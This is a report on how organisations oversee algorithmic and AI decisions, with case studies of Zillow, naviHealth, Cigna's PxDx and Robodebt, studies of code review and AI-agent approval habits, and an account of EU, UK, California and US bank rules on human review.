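No court has decided between these accounts. The *Order* (2022) from the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington let most of the case proceed, but the court had to accept the investors' allegations as true at that stage. *Zillow agrees to pay $212.5M to settle investor lawsuit* (Bishop, 2026) reports a settlement that still needs a court's approval and would not establish that the allegations were correct.

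If the analyst's account is right, Zillow had the problem that Gaube and colleagues warn of, where people are responsible for preventing harm but have no power to prevent it. He said the company judged him partly on the accuracy of his valuations, even though the add-ons changed the prices. It also asked him to review homes that hadn't sold after 60 or 90 days, and he always concluded that they would have sold at his price. An independent reviewer would have been more convincing, because the analyst was assessing his own valuations.

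Both sides' accounts support the lesson that a firm adjusting its prices for a rising market should set an end date for the adjustment and decide beforehand what fall in price growth would cancel it sooner. Zillow made such an adjustment and did not undo it fast enough when the market slowed. The complaint's figures suggest that it had little room for error. Zillow had earned about 5.5% per home before interest in the first quarter of 2021, and was aiming for between a 2% loss and a 2% gain. An add-on of 7 to 8% would by itself have turned that 5.5% into a loss of roughly 2%, even if prices had kept rising as quickly.

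Zillow checked its offers against actual sale prices. In February 2021 its chief analytics officer said that homes whose owners had turned Zillow down were selling for within 1% of its offers. This was a clever way to test offers on homes Zillow never bought, but it covered only the owners who refused. Owners are more likely to accept an offer that is too high, so Zillow could have been overpaying for the homes it did buy even if the offers in the check were accurate.

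The company also introduced a new version of its price-estimating model in June 2021, when, according to the complaint, the add-ons were growing. Making two changes at once makes it hard to tell which caused a bad result. Trying each change in a few cities first, while leaving other cities unchanged, would have helped to separate their effects.

### When an update moves the errors

An update that makes an AI system more accurate can still make its users' decisions less accurate. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019) gives the example of a doctor who has learned over a year of working with an AI that she can trust its advice on elderly patients. If an update introduces errors for those patients, she has no reason to look for them.

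Suppose the AI handles 500 elderly and 500 younger patients. The old version is right for 490 of the elderly and 400 of the younger ones. Staff accept everything about the elderly and check the rest, where they catch 70% of the errors and never reverse a correct output. The new version is right for 460 of the elderly and 470 of the younger patients:

| Out of 1,000 patients | Old version | New version, same habits | New version, staff check everyone |
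|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone is right | 890 | 930 | 930 |
| Right after staff checks | 960 | 951 | 979 |
| Overrides | 70 | 21 | 49 |

The AI has improved by 40 cases, but the final result is worse by nine. The override rate has dropped from 7% to 2%, which a manager could easily take as proof that the update succeeded. Once staff learn where the new version makes errors, it is clearly better than the old one, though they have to check twice as many patients.

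Retraining by the organisation's own engineers can do the same damage as a provider's update. Before either change, someone should run a set of past cases through both versions and list those that only the old version got right. In this example, the list would include at least 30 cases among the elderly. Staff need to hear about that group, preferably with a few of the cases to practise on. Telling them only that accuracy has improved, though true, would encourage them to check less.

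Developers can also reduce the problem during training. The 2019 paper proposes adding a penalty to the quantity the model minimises, to discourage updates that clash with what users have learned. This can reduce accuracy, and the developer chooses how much to give up. The penalty makes most sense where staff can't easily relearn the system, such as in a department with many temporary doctors. A team of five who meet every morning could probably talk through the new errors instead.

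### Advance plans for medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets medical device manufacturers agree some updates with it before making them, through a predetermined change control plan. Its final guidance on these plans for AI devices is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). Vecchione explains in *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan* that a plan should describe the intended changes, set out how the manufacturer will develop, validate and introduce them, and assess their impact.

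Brown and Szewczyk (2025) say in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* that a manufacturer with such a plan doesn't need to submit a new marketing application for each change it covers, though other changes can still require one. For example, the maker of a head-scan tool might plan to retrain it on images from new scanners, and promise to release the new version only if it misses no more bleeds than the current one on a fixed set of scans. The guidance is advisory, and the law firm Knobbe Martens quotes the FDA's statement that its guidance documents "do not establish legally enforceable responsibilities".

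These plans make updates more predictable and require the manufacturer to choose its test before it knows the result. The hospital still has work to do, because an update could pass the test on head scans overall but increase errors for a type of patient whose scans radiologists had stopped checking closely. A hospital should therefore ask for the plan, the date of each update and the test results broken down by patient group.

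### Choosing what to change

When a rate crosses a limit, the first step is to rule out dull explanations such as a logging fault or an unusual mix of cases. The reviewer can then split the overrides by software version, type of case and member of staff. A jump that begins on the day of an update suggests a different remedy from one confined to a single office. The main choices are these:

| Choice | When it fits | Main drawback |
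|---|---|---|
| Change a threshold | The system still ranks cases well but raises too many or too few alerts | Fewer false alarms usually mean more missed cases |
| Restrict use | It fails for one group, product or site | Staff have to know which cases are excluded |
| Retrain | Conditions have changed for good, and enough new data exist | New errors may appear where staff don't expect them |
| Freeze | Incoming data or frequent updates are unreliable | The system can't adapt in the meantime |
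| Revert | An update caused the problem | The old version may not suit new laws or conditions |
| Withdraw | Errors could do serious harm and no quick repair exists | Staff lose the correct outputs too |

*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports on a model that, at the chosen threshold, detected 62% of 1,049 sepsis cases in about 32,000 hospital stays. It produced six false alerts for every true one, or roughly 3,800 false alerts, and missed about 400 cases. The choice of threshold can have serious consequences, so moving it is a decision for clinicians as well as the technical team.

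The cause of a problem limits how an organisation can respond. Reverting to an earlier version can undo a bad update, but it won't help if the problem is that the housing market has changed. Retraining would have done little for the Michigan hospital in April 2020, because it had only a few weeks of data on Covid-19 patients. The hospital could have restricted the alerts to patients without Covid-19 if it had been able to identify those patients quickly, or raised the alert threshold without knowing which cases would be missed. Switching the alerts off was crude, but staff could do it at once and reverse it later.

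Wong and colleagues consider any health system that uses AI alerts responsible for being able to assess and disable them quickly. This requires someone on duty to have the authority to pause the system without calling a committee. Restarting it can reasonably take longer and need more people's agreement, because leaving it off for an extra week does limited harm if staff can work without it. If they can't, the organisation has to arrange a fallback in advance, such as the older rules or extra staff.

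Each of these changes also makes the old control limits unreliable. If the bank raises a threshold and its staff then override 5% of recommendations, a normal week would fall near the bottom of the old range of 4.4% to 11.6% and look almost suspicious. The owner should start a new chart, note the version and date, and audit more cases than usual until there are enough weeks of data to set new limits.

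## Investigations and surveys of oversight in practice

Managers can also keep an override rate within its limits by putting pressure on staff. Staff may have a written right to disagree with a system but know that using that right will count against them. Trials and override logs seldom reveal this pressure, so the best evidence comes from journalists, court papers and public inquiries. These sources mostly cover failures, so they can show how a right to override becomes worthless but not how often that happens.

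### The 1% target at naviHealth

naviHealth belongs to UnitedHealth Group, the largest US health insurer. It managed nursing-home stays for patients leaving hospital who had Medicare Advantage, the private alternative to the public insurance for older Americans. Its software, nH Predict, compared each patient with similar people in a database of 6 million and predicted how many days she would need. Ross and Herman (2023), in a series for the health news outlet STAT, used internal documents and interviews with former employees to find out what staff did with the prediction.

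A case manager, often a trained therapist, ran the software, collected the patient's records and recommended either paying for more days or ending payment. One of the company's physicians then decided. Formally, both could depart from the date the software predicted.

But case managers had a target of keeping their patients' stays within 3% of the software's prediction in 2022, and within 1% in 2023. naviHealth calculated this across all of a case manager's patients, so if the software predicted a total of 100 days for ten patients in 2023, their stays could add up to no more than 101.

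One case manager had 27 patients, including a man with a predicted stay of 17 days. If all 27 had the same prediction, their predicted stays would total 459 days, and the target would allow fewer than five extra days across the group. If the predictions were right on average but individual stays varied around them with a standard deviation of 10 days, the total would have a standard deviation of 10 × √27, or about 52 days. The case manager would then miss the target about 46% of the time by chance. Even with 400 patients, she would miss it 37% of the time. She could meet it reliably only by ending stays on the predicted dates.

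The 2023 target also counted short stays, for instance when a patient soon returned to hospital. The unused days would offset another patient's longer stay, so a patient's relapse could improve the case manager's figures.

Former employees said managers questioned staff who repeatedly asked for extensions and suggested they might need retraining. Amber Lynch, an occupational therapist, said naviHealth fired her for missing performance goals, including this one, and for late paperwork. The case managers Ross and Herman interviewed in late 2023 said most of their requests for extensions failed.

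The physicians were a weak safeguard. When staff complained in 2021 that payment was ending for patients who still needed intravenous antibiotics, a supervisor replied that one physician "isn't necessarily reading and looking at everything we're doing". Case managers were also short of time. One, who had 27 patients and had recently had 40 in a single week, said it was impossible to process all the information properly.

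A training document also told staff how to answer a nurse who thought it was not safe for a patient to leave. They were to explain that the software had already compared the patient with others of similar severity, and ask, "Why would this patient be any different?" naviHealth said the question was meant to draw out evidence for a longer stay. Asking for evidence is reasonable, but it makes the software's prediction the default and leaves the nurse to disprove it.

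UnitedHealth denies that it uses the tool to refuse care or rewards staff for doing so. It says medical directors make these decisions under Medicare's rules. It also says that the target was one of several measures and relied on company-wide data, and that when staff missed it, supervisors only looked for the reasons. This partly fits the reporting, in which a physician made each final decision but relied on a file prepared by someone with a target to meet. Several of the former employees thought the predictions were useful and objected only to how managers applied them.

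In *Estate of Gene B. Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc* (2023), filed in November, patients' families allege that the company used the 1% target to limit its employees' discretion, and disciplined and dismissed those who deviated. The plaintiffs in *Barrows et al v. Humana Inc* (2023) make the same allegation about the target at Humana, an insurer that used naviHealth's services. Becker's reports in *Judge denies UnitedHealth’s bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case* that the claims against UnitedHealth focus on whether it kept a promise in its insurance terms that clinical staff and physicians would make coverage decisions.

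No court has yet ruled on whether the allegations are true. In March 2026 a judge ordered UnitedHealth to hand over documents in six of the seven disputed categories, some only in part, according to Becker's *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*. By August the two sides were arguing over whether the company could add a new defence (*Estate of Gene B. Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc*, 2026). In late September, Potter (2026) confirmed in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New* that UnitedHealth and Humana were both still fighting their cases.

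Potter, a critic of the industry, also explains where the widely quoted "90% error rate" of nH Predict comes from. The families allege that patients won about 90% of their appeals, but that only about 0.2% of patients appealed, or about two for every 1,000 denials. Patients with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the 90% figure is very weak evidence about the other 998 denials.

### Seconds per claim at Cigna

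Cigna, another large US insurer, used a system called PxDx to compare the test or treatment on a claim with the patient's diagnosis. If the two didn't match on an approved list, the system marked the claim for refusal. PxDx was much simpler than a predictive model, and Cigna (2025) denies in its court papers that it is an "algorithm". Many states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer refuses it on medical grounds, so Cigna's medical directors signed the refusals.

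ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, reported in March 2023 that Cigna doctors had refused more than 300,000 claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A former Cigna doctor described submitting 50 claims at a time in about ten seconds. According to an internal spreadsheet, one medical director refused 121,000 of them. That would take about 40 hours at 1.2 seconds each, but more than 8,000 hours, or about four years of full-time work, at four minutes each, so she could not have examined each claim.

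The savings depended on doctors not looking closely at claims. In 2014, Cigna considered adding a test for nerve damage to the list. It expected to refuse 17,800 more claims a year and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per claim. Former executives said an ordinary refusal, reviewed by a nurse and a doctor, could cost a few hundred dollars to process. Proper review would therefore have cost more than it saved.

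Cigna also estimated that only 5% of people would appeal against a PxDx refusal. Nick van Terheyden, a physician, appealed when Cigna refused to cover a $350 blood test that had confirmed he had a vitamin D deficiency. A second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal on the grounds that van Terheyden had no earlier record of a deficiency. An outside reviewer overturned it seven months after the test.

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and denied that its doctors could reject claims without examining them. It said the system speeds up payment for routine screenings, and that nobody goes without care because the review happens after treatment. That last point is fair, but a patient whose claim is wrongly refused still gets the bill. ProPublica could not establish how many claims the system approved, so the figures don't show what proportion it marked for refusal.

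Time pressure can also weaken review by doctors who do open the file. In *A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her* (2024), Rucker and Armstrong describe the work of Debby Day, a Cigna medical director who reviewed cases that nurses had flagged. No AI made these recommendations, but Day was in the same position as someone who checks an AI's output. Cigna's monthly dashboard gave her four minutes for a request to approve treatment in advance. The reporters worked out a formula that matched the scores of 87% of the doctors listed:

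*Score = cases decided × minutes allotted per case ÷ minutes worked*

Cigna told Day to raise her score to at least 70% or risk dismissal. With four minutes allotted per case, that meant 84 decisions in an eight-hour day, or one every 5.7 minutes. A doctor who spent 12 minutes on each case would score 33%. The score did not count mistakes caught. In one case, Day found that a nurse had entered the mother's name as the patient on a request for a newborn's epilepsy evaluation, an error that would almost certainly have led to a refusal. Day also asked how often appeals overturned the doctors' decisions, and says nobody would tell her.

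Cigna said that the four minutes were an average, not a limit, and that it used the dashboard mainly to work out how many doctors it needed. It added that refusing a case takes longer than approving one, so pressure to work fast would not encourage refusals. Day and another former medical director disagreed, because the nurses had already written the refusal wording and the doctor only had to paste it in. If they are right, time pressure favours whichever answer is already prepared, which with an AI system is usually the AI's.

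Patients have sued Cigna over PxDx in California. Bloomberg Law's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court's Go-Ahead* (2025) reports that a judge let part of the case proceed and dismissed the claims for unpaid benefits, but allowed the plaintiffs to amend those claims. By August 2026, two named plaintiffs remained in *Kisting-Leung et al v. Cigna Corp* (2026), and both sides were asking for more time to gather evidence and to argue over whether the case should become a class action.

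### No check before the debt: Robodebt

In Australia's Robodebt scheme, the government removed most human checking. The welfare agency compared the income people reported each fortnight with their annual income in tax records. If the two didn't match and the person didn't explain why, software spread the annual figure evenly over 26 fortnights and calculated a debt.

A woman might have earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the other half. The software would have averaged her annual income of A$26,000 and treated her as earning A$1,000 every fortnight, even when she had no work. She would have appeared to owe money even though she had reported everything correctly.

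Compliance officers used to investigate such mismatches themselves, often by asking employers for pay records. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry, described how the government instead left people to find the evidence, sometimes for jobs they had left years before. Cases rose from about 20,000 a year to as many as 20,000 a week. The government had promised large savings in its budget, and paying staff to check every case would have reduced those savings.

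People inside the government objected. Lawyers in the social services department advised in 2014, before the scheme began, that the law did not allow debts based on averaged income. In 2017 Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, wrote to the head of the department that ran the scheme about the errors she was seeing, but the scheme continued until late 2019.

Ministers defended the scheme for years. In a November 2019 court case, the government conceded that a debt calculated in this way was unlawful, and in 2020 it promised refunds. The Federal Court approved a settlement of A$112 million in 2021, after hearing that the government had wrongly claimed about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million, subject to the court's approval.

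Robodebt used simple arithmetic, so it is not evidence of how people react to AI predictions. It does show that a right to correct individual cases is not enough. Taylor could see that the method was wrong, but she had no power to stop it. Front-line staff also need a way to reach someone who can suspend the whole system, and that person should not be responsible for delivering the savings.

### When reviewers run out of time

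Review can also become superficial when reviewers are under no pressure to agree. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* uses data on 802 developers at a company that, in June 2025, gave its engineers twelve months to double their output with AI, measured in finished code changes per engineer. The company met the target in the tenth month. The target did not cover review, and the load on each reviewer roughly doubled.

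The share of changes on which a reviewer wrote a comment fell from about 39% to 21%, while the share approved without comment stayed at about half. But the total number of changes also grew 3.1-fold. Applying the shares to the totals gives a rough picture of what happened to the work:

| For every 100 code changes before | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer wrote a comment | 39 | 65 |
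| Reviewer approved without comment | 50 | about 150 |
| No human review | 11 | 99 |
| Total | 100 | about 310 |

The typical reviewer still commented on about three changes a month, which suggests that people had a fairly fixed capacity for detailed review. The other changes received approval without comment or automated review, and the number of changes that no human reviewed rose about ninefold.

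This did not lead to a visible drop in quality. The share of changes that reversed an earlier change fell slightly, and developers who adopted AI had no more of their work reversed. Within two weeks of an AI-written change, its author was no more likely to submit a bug fix in the same repository than a new feature. Reviewers weren't especially lenient towards AI-written code either. After the target was announced, AI-written changes took about 20% longer to get from first review to approval than other changes of similar size by the same author, and drew about 9% more comments.

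These results are somewhat reassuring, but a reversal happens only after someone has noticed a fault, and faults may take longer to notice if fewer people read the code. The measures also leave out service failures and code that has become hard to maintain. Losing the old reviews may have done little harm if they caught few serious faults. The company could find out by having experienced engineers review a random sample of the changes that nobody checked.

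The study recommends setting targets for review as well as output, and deciding in advance which changes can go ahead without a human reviewer. Deciding in advance lets a company exempt low-risk changes. If it leaves the choice to overloaded reviewers, the exemptions will depend on how busy each reviewer is.

### Approval habits with AI agents

Coding agents provide the clearest records of how people change their checking as they gain experience, because the software logs each approval. In Anthropic's 2026 study of its own agent, new users let it act without asking for approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users.

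The logs don't show whether experienced users interrupted at the right moments or what they missed. People who had a bad experience with the agent may have stopped using it, leaving the more trusting users in the experienced group. Anthropic also sells the agent, though the data are usage records rather than opinions.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined code review in public AI-related projects from 224 organisations on GitHub, a website for sharing code. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of changes with no trace of AI use, much the same as in early 2024. For changes with traces of AI use, the rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower.

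The gap disappeared when the researchers gave each contributor equal weight, which suggests that a few very productive people caused it. Suppose nine developers each submit 10 AI-written changes and colleagues review 80% of them, while a tenth submits 300 and colleagues review 30%. The average review rate per developer is 75%, but colleagues review only about 42% of all changes. Among contributors the researchers call "fleet operators", apparently people who run many agents at once, the review rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%. This group therefore already got less review than others before agents became common.

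An organisation should look at review rates for each person as well as for the whole team. A limit on each person's unreviewed changes might work better than a general reminder to check AI-written code.

*On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most changes people made with AI in open-source projects were closed without an explicit review. About two-thirds came from contributors with no ownership of the code they were changing. Projects accepted changes made with AI faster, and with less scrutiny, from contributors with little ownership than from core members. The reverse was true for changes made without AI. Some maintainers may have read the code without leaving a formal review, so there was probably more checking than the records show.

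Some technology companies have concluded that having people approve every step an AI agent takes doesn't work. In *Why Amazon Says Human-in-the-Loop AI Oversight Is Failing* (Hembree, 2026), Eric Brandwine, a senior security engineer at Amazon, expects people who repeatedly approve agents' actions to start well but soon do a poor job. Amazon instead limits what each agent can do, logs its actions and holds a named person responsible for them. Brandwine gives no figures, and Amazon has a commercial interest in this approach because customers can run far more agents if nobody has to approve each step. The approach also needs people to read the logs, which is more repetitive checking.

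### What managers report in surveys

Investigations tend to start where someone has complained or leaked documents, while surveys also cover organisations where nothing has gone wrong. *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals* (Nong and colleagues, 2025) used answers from 2,425 hospitals to a 2023 American Hospital Association survey. Of these hospitals, 65% used predictive models. Among those that did, 61% had used data from their own health system to evaluate models for accuracy, and 44% had used such data to evaluate them for bias.

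Of the 65% of hospitals that used predictive models, 61% reported checking the models' accuracy locally, so about a quarter of all the hospitals used models without reporting a local check. Hospitals with more money and those that had built their own models were more likely to check. The 61% figure probably overstates how many hospitals keep checking, because a hospital that tested a model only once, before launch, could also report a check.

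The US health department's technology office reported higher figures from the 2024 survey in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI* (2025). Among hospitals that used predictive AI, 82% said they evaluated it for accuracy and 79% said they evaluated or monitored it after launch. However, "monitoring" could mean anything from a weekly audit to an annual vendor update. The person answering for a hospital is also typically in charge of its technology and may not know what happens on the wards.

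One of the largest surveys outside health care is the OECD's *Algorithmic Management in the Workplace* (2025), for which Milanez, Lemmens and Ruggiu surveyed more than 6,000 mid-level managers in six countries about software that instructs, monitors or evaluates workers. In the United States, 90% of firms used such software, compared with an average of 79% in France, Germany, Italy and Spain, and 40% in Japan. The definition includes simple tools that few people would call AI.

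In the same survey, 28% of managers were concerned that it was unclear who was accountable if the software made a wrong decision, and 27% that they could not easily follow its logic. Managers in the second group would find it hard to judge when to overrule the software, even if their firm allows it. The true percentages could be higher, since the managers were describing tools their own firms had chosen.

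A policy on human review is weak evidence that staff carry out the reviews. UnitedHealth and Cigna could both have told a survey that a doctor makes the final decision, and this would have been formally true. Researchers would learn more by asking for numbers from a recent month, such as how many outputs each reviewer handled, how long a typical review took and how many outputs staff changed. They could also ask whether disagreeing with the system would make staff miss a target.

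They should put these questions to reviewers as well as managers. naviHealth described its 1% target as one measure among several, but its former case managers said they could lose their jobs for missing it.

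## What the law requires after launch

Laws on human oversight mostly deal with whether reviewers have the power and knowledge to disagree with an AI system. They rarely cover whether reviewers have time to disagree, or whether doing so would count against them under a target like naviHealth's. The most detailed of these laws is the European Union's AI Act of 2024, whose main duties apply to "high-risk" systems. These include AI used for certain listed purposes, such as hiring and lending, and some AI in regulated products, such as medical devices.

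The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Regulation (EU) 2026/1744) amended the Act in July 2026. It postponed the high-risk rules and weakened a duty to train staff, but it did not change Articles 14 and 26, which contain the main rules on human oversight.

### Who has to do what under the AI Act

Providers have to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Article 14, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, lists what the overseers must be able to do, as far as is appropriate for the system:

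- understand its abilities and limits, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse any output, or decide not to use the system at all
- stop it safely

A system could meet all these requirements without anyone ever overriding it, so a lot depends on the deployer. Article 26, in the European Commission's edition, requires deployers to give the job to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Deployers must also:

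- follow the provider's instructions and monitor the system on the basis of them
- make sure that any input data they control is relevant and representative
- keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, as far as they control them
- tell workers before using the system on them, and tell people when it makes or helps to make decisions about them
- suspend the system, and inform the provider and the regulator, if they have reason to think it may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights
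- report serious incidents immediately

"Support" is the only word in this list that might cover time. A regulator could reasonably argue that a reviewer with five seconds per case lacks the necessary support, but no court has ruled on this because the rule doesn't apply yet. The monitoring duty depends on the provider's instructions, so if they are vague, the deployer is required to monitor little. Article 26 also doesn't require deployers to record why staff overrode an output, although hospitals have found those reasons to be among the most useful things to know.

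*AI's human in the loop means you*, an opinion piece by McClune (2026), complains that nobody says who the overseer is or how to enforce the role. Article 26 deliberately leaves deployers free to organise the work themselves, which makes sense for a law that covers both hospitals and recruitment agencies. The Commission still has to issue guidelines on the deployer's duties, but Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA, has already published its *Human oversight guideline* on Article 14. Technical standards are further behind. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, since updated), only one of the official standards for high-risk AI had appeared by October 2026, and it covers providers' quality management.

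**AI literacy.** Article 4 applies to every provider and deployer, whatever the risk of their systems. It used to require them to take measures to ensure, "to their best extent", that staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy, meaning the skills and knowledge to use AI in an informed way. Since 27 July 2026 it has required them only to take measures to support the development of AI literacy, and they do not have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level.

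*Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent online guide to the amendment, describes this as a change from a duty of result to a duty of effort. That slightly exaggerates the change, because the old wording already required only effort, as the side-by-side comparison in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. A deployer can now probably comply by running a sensible course without testing whether anyone learned to spot errors. This is a weak safeguard, because the doctors in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour course still followed many of the planted errors. For high-risk systems, though, Article 26 still requires overseers to be competent, and a certificate of attendance may not prove that they are.

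The high-risk rules, including Articles 14 and 26, apply from 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Guides written before the amendment give earlier dates.

Systems already on the market when the rules start to apply are exempt until their design changes significantly. The exemption also covers copies sold later, as long as the design stays the same. Systems intended for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed. The exemption gives providers a reason to put off redesigning an old system, even when a deployer's staff keep reporting the same fault. A small change to a threshold probably wouldn't end the exemption, but a deployer that wants a major repair may have to press for one in its contract.

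Many systems will never be high-risk. Under the amendment, AI used solely for purposes such as efficiency, convenience or performance optimisation is not a safety component unless its failure would endanger people. Articles 14 and 26 would therefore probably not apply to the pump warnings in Herrmann's factory if a breakdown only cost money. The factory would still have the literacy duty, and EU countries may keep or introduce laws that protect workers more strongly.

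### A recruitment team's month

Suppose a company in the EU receives 1,200 job applications a month. An AI tool that first came onto the market in 2028 ranks them, and recruiters read the top 100. The Commission's draft guidelines, summarised in Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system* (2026), classify ranking tools as high-risk. Adding a human reviewer "has no effect on the classification". Software that only extracts information from CVs or schedules interviews can qualify for an exception.

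The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI* (2026) are not binding, and they note that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with final authority. But a company would be unwise to count on the court being more lenient than the guidelines about a tool that decides whose application gets read.

The Act sets no monthly timetable, so the routine below is itself partly good practice:

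| Task | Legal duty | Good practice |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | Make sure overseers still have the competence, training, authority and support they need | Ask them privately whether their targets discourage disagreement |
| Monitoring | Carry out the checks in the provider's instructions | Read a random sample of low-ranked applications without seeing the rank |
| Input data | Check that any data the company controls is relevant and representative | Compare this month's applicants with earlier ones |
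| Records | Keep the system's logs for at least six months | Also record overrides, reasons and results, within the limits of privacy law |
| Applicants | Tell them that the company uses the system | Tell them how to ask for a person to look again |
| Problems | Suspend the system and report if it may endanger fundamental rights | Decide beforehand what gap between groups would start an investigation |

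The random sample is probably the most useful item, but the Act doesn't specifically require it. A recruiter would need five hours to read 100 of the 1,100 lower-ranked applications at three minutes each. If she found four people who belonged on the shortlist, that would suggest the tool had missed about 44 that month. Even if she found none, the tool could still have missed about 30.

The company might also discover that the tool unlawfully marks down women. This could well be a serious incident under the Act, which defines the term to include a malfunction that leads to a breach of EU rules protecting fundamental rights. If so, the company would have to inform the provider immediately, and then the importer or distributor and the authorities. A recruiter could help some of the women by moving them up the list, but the company would still have to report the incident.

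A company that asks a general-purpose chatbot to rank job applications can take on far more duties. According to Data Protection Report, using a general-purpose tool for a high-risk purpose can turn a deployer into a provider, which must assess, document and register the system. A recruiter could cause this by accident, so the company needs a rule about such use, and preferably a technical block.

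### Automated decisions in the EU, the UK and California

Nobody reads most of the 1,100 lower-ranked applications, so data protection law may treat those applicants as having been rejected automatically. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects. The law allows exceptions, such as when the person explicitly consents, but the person can usually still ask for human intervention and contest the result.

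In the 2023 SCHUFA case, the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit agency's score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. By the same reasoning, a ranking that determines which applications recruiters read probably counts too. If they read only the top 100, their careful work on those would not help the company defend its treatment of the rest.

Article 22 doesn't define how much human involvement is enough. European regulators' 2018 guidelines require a reviewer who considers all the relevant data and has the authority and competence to change the decision. The regulators also told organisations to record the human involvement in their impact assessments. The Commission proposed new wording for Article 22 in November 2025, separately from the AI Act amendment, so the text may change.

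Erskine-Fox explains in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* that, since 5 February 2026, UK law on automated decision-making has moved from a general ban with narrow exceptions to a more permissive system with safeguards. Strict limits remain for sensitive data, such as health records.

A decision now counts as solely automated if it involves "no meaningful human involvement", the phrase used in the law-enforcement rules, *Automated individual decision-making* (2018), as amended. The general rules use the same test. In March 2026, the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), published draft guidance on what the phrase means. Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment* explains that, in recruitment, a person must be able to influence the decision before it takes effect and have the authority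 to change it. A recruiter who could only reopen a rejection after a complaint would not meet those requirements.

The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) cites evidence that organisations apply the idea of "meaningful human involvement" inconsistently. This may be because "meaningful" could describe either a careful reading or a quick look by a senior member of staff.

California's privacy regulator has written a more exact definition. Its rules took effect in January 2026 and give businesses until 1 January 2027 to comply with the part on automated decisions. They cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human judgement in significant decisions about areas such as work, lending, housing, education and health care. A person counts as involved only if she:

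1. knows how to interpret the output and use it to make the decision
2. reviews and analyses the output along with any other relevant information
3. has the authority to make or change the decision

By this standard, submitting 50 decisions in ten seconds, as a former Cigna doctor described, would not count as human involvement. A regulator would still need evidence of how long the reviewer spent and what she opened, which is difficult to get if the company keeps no such records.

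Under all three of these laws, a decision is exempt from some or all of the rules on automated decisions if a person meaningfully reviews it. This gives companies an incentive to add a reviewer who does very little and call her work meaningful. The AI Act avoids this problem because a high-risk system remains high-risk when a person joins the process.

### Model risk guidance for US banks

American banks had official guidance on faulty models long before the AI Act. On 17 April 2026, three regulators replaced the main text, which dated from 2011. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) recommends "effective challenge", in which experts criticise a model throughout its life. They need enough independence to stay objective and enough standing in the organisation to get changes made. The pricing analysts in the Zillow complaint had the expertise but, by their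 own account, lacked the standing to get changes made.

Effective challenge concerns people who examine the model, rather than loan officers who disagree with individual outputs. The 2011 guidance also covered those officers, telling banks to find out why staff overrode a model and to track how the overrides performed. It treated a high override rate, or overrides that consistently improved results, as a sign that the model might need rebuilding. The 2026 guidance recommends listening to users' feedback, but its sections on using and monitoring models don't mention overrides, though banks that already track them have good reason to continue.

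The new guidance is also not enforceable. Regulators will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, though they can still act if poor management of models leads to illegal or unsafe practices. The guidance is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and it excludes generative AI and AI agents. The three regulators plan to ask for information on how banks use these systems, according to a bulletin from one of them, the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026). If a bank replaces its credit-scoring model with an AI agent, the guidance will no longer cover its credit scoring until the regulators issue something further.

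| Rules | Authority | Competence | Time | Evidence of real review | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 26 | Required | Required | Only if "support" includes it | System logs, but no reasons for overrides | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| GDPR, Article 22 | In regulators' guidelines | In regulators' guidelines | Not specified | Guidelines say to record human involvement | In force |
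| UK rules | Expected by the regulator | Not defined in the statute | Not specified | Involvement must be "meaningful" | In force since February 2026 |
| California rules | Required | Required | Not specified | Reviewer must analyse the output and other information | Compliance due by 1 January 2027 |
| US bank guidance | Recommended for experts who challenge a model | Recommended for the same experts | Not specified | Documentation and comparison with real outcomes | Not enforceable |

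None of the provisions in the table requires an organisation to measure how many of the AI's mistakes its reviewers catch, though that figure is the most direct evidence that a review works. Regulators could ask for the results of planted-error tests, together with the spread of review times. A fixed minimum time per case would be a crude rule, because some cases need only seconds.

### Utah's prescribing pilot

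These laws don't set out how review should change as an organisation gains experience with a system. A pilot in Utah does. It began on 5 October 2026 with the state's approval, and lets an AI system from the company Nolla Health issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. Becker's Hospital Review reported that month on the three stages:

| Patients | What physicians do |
|---|---|
| First 100 | Approve every prescription before it takes effect |
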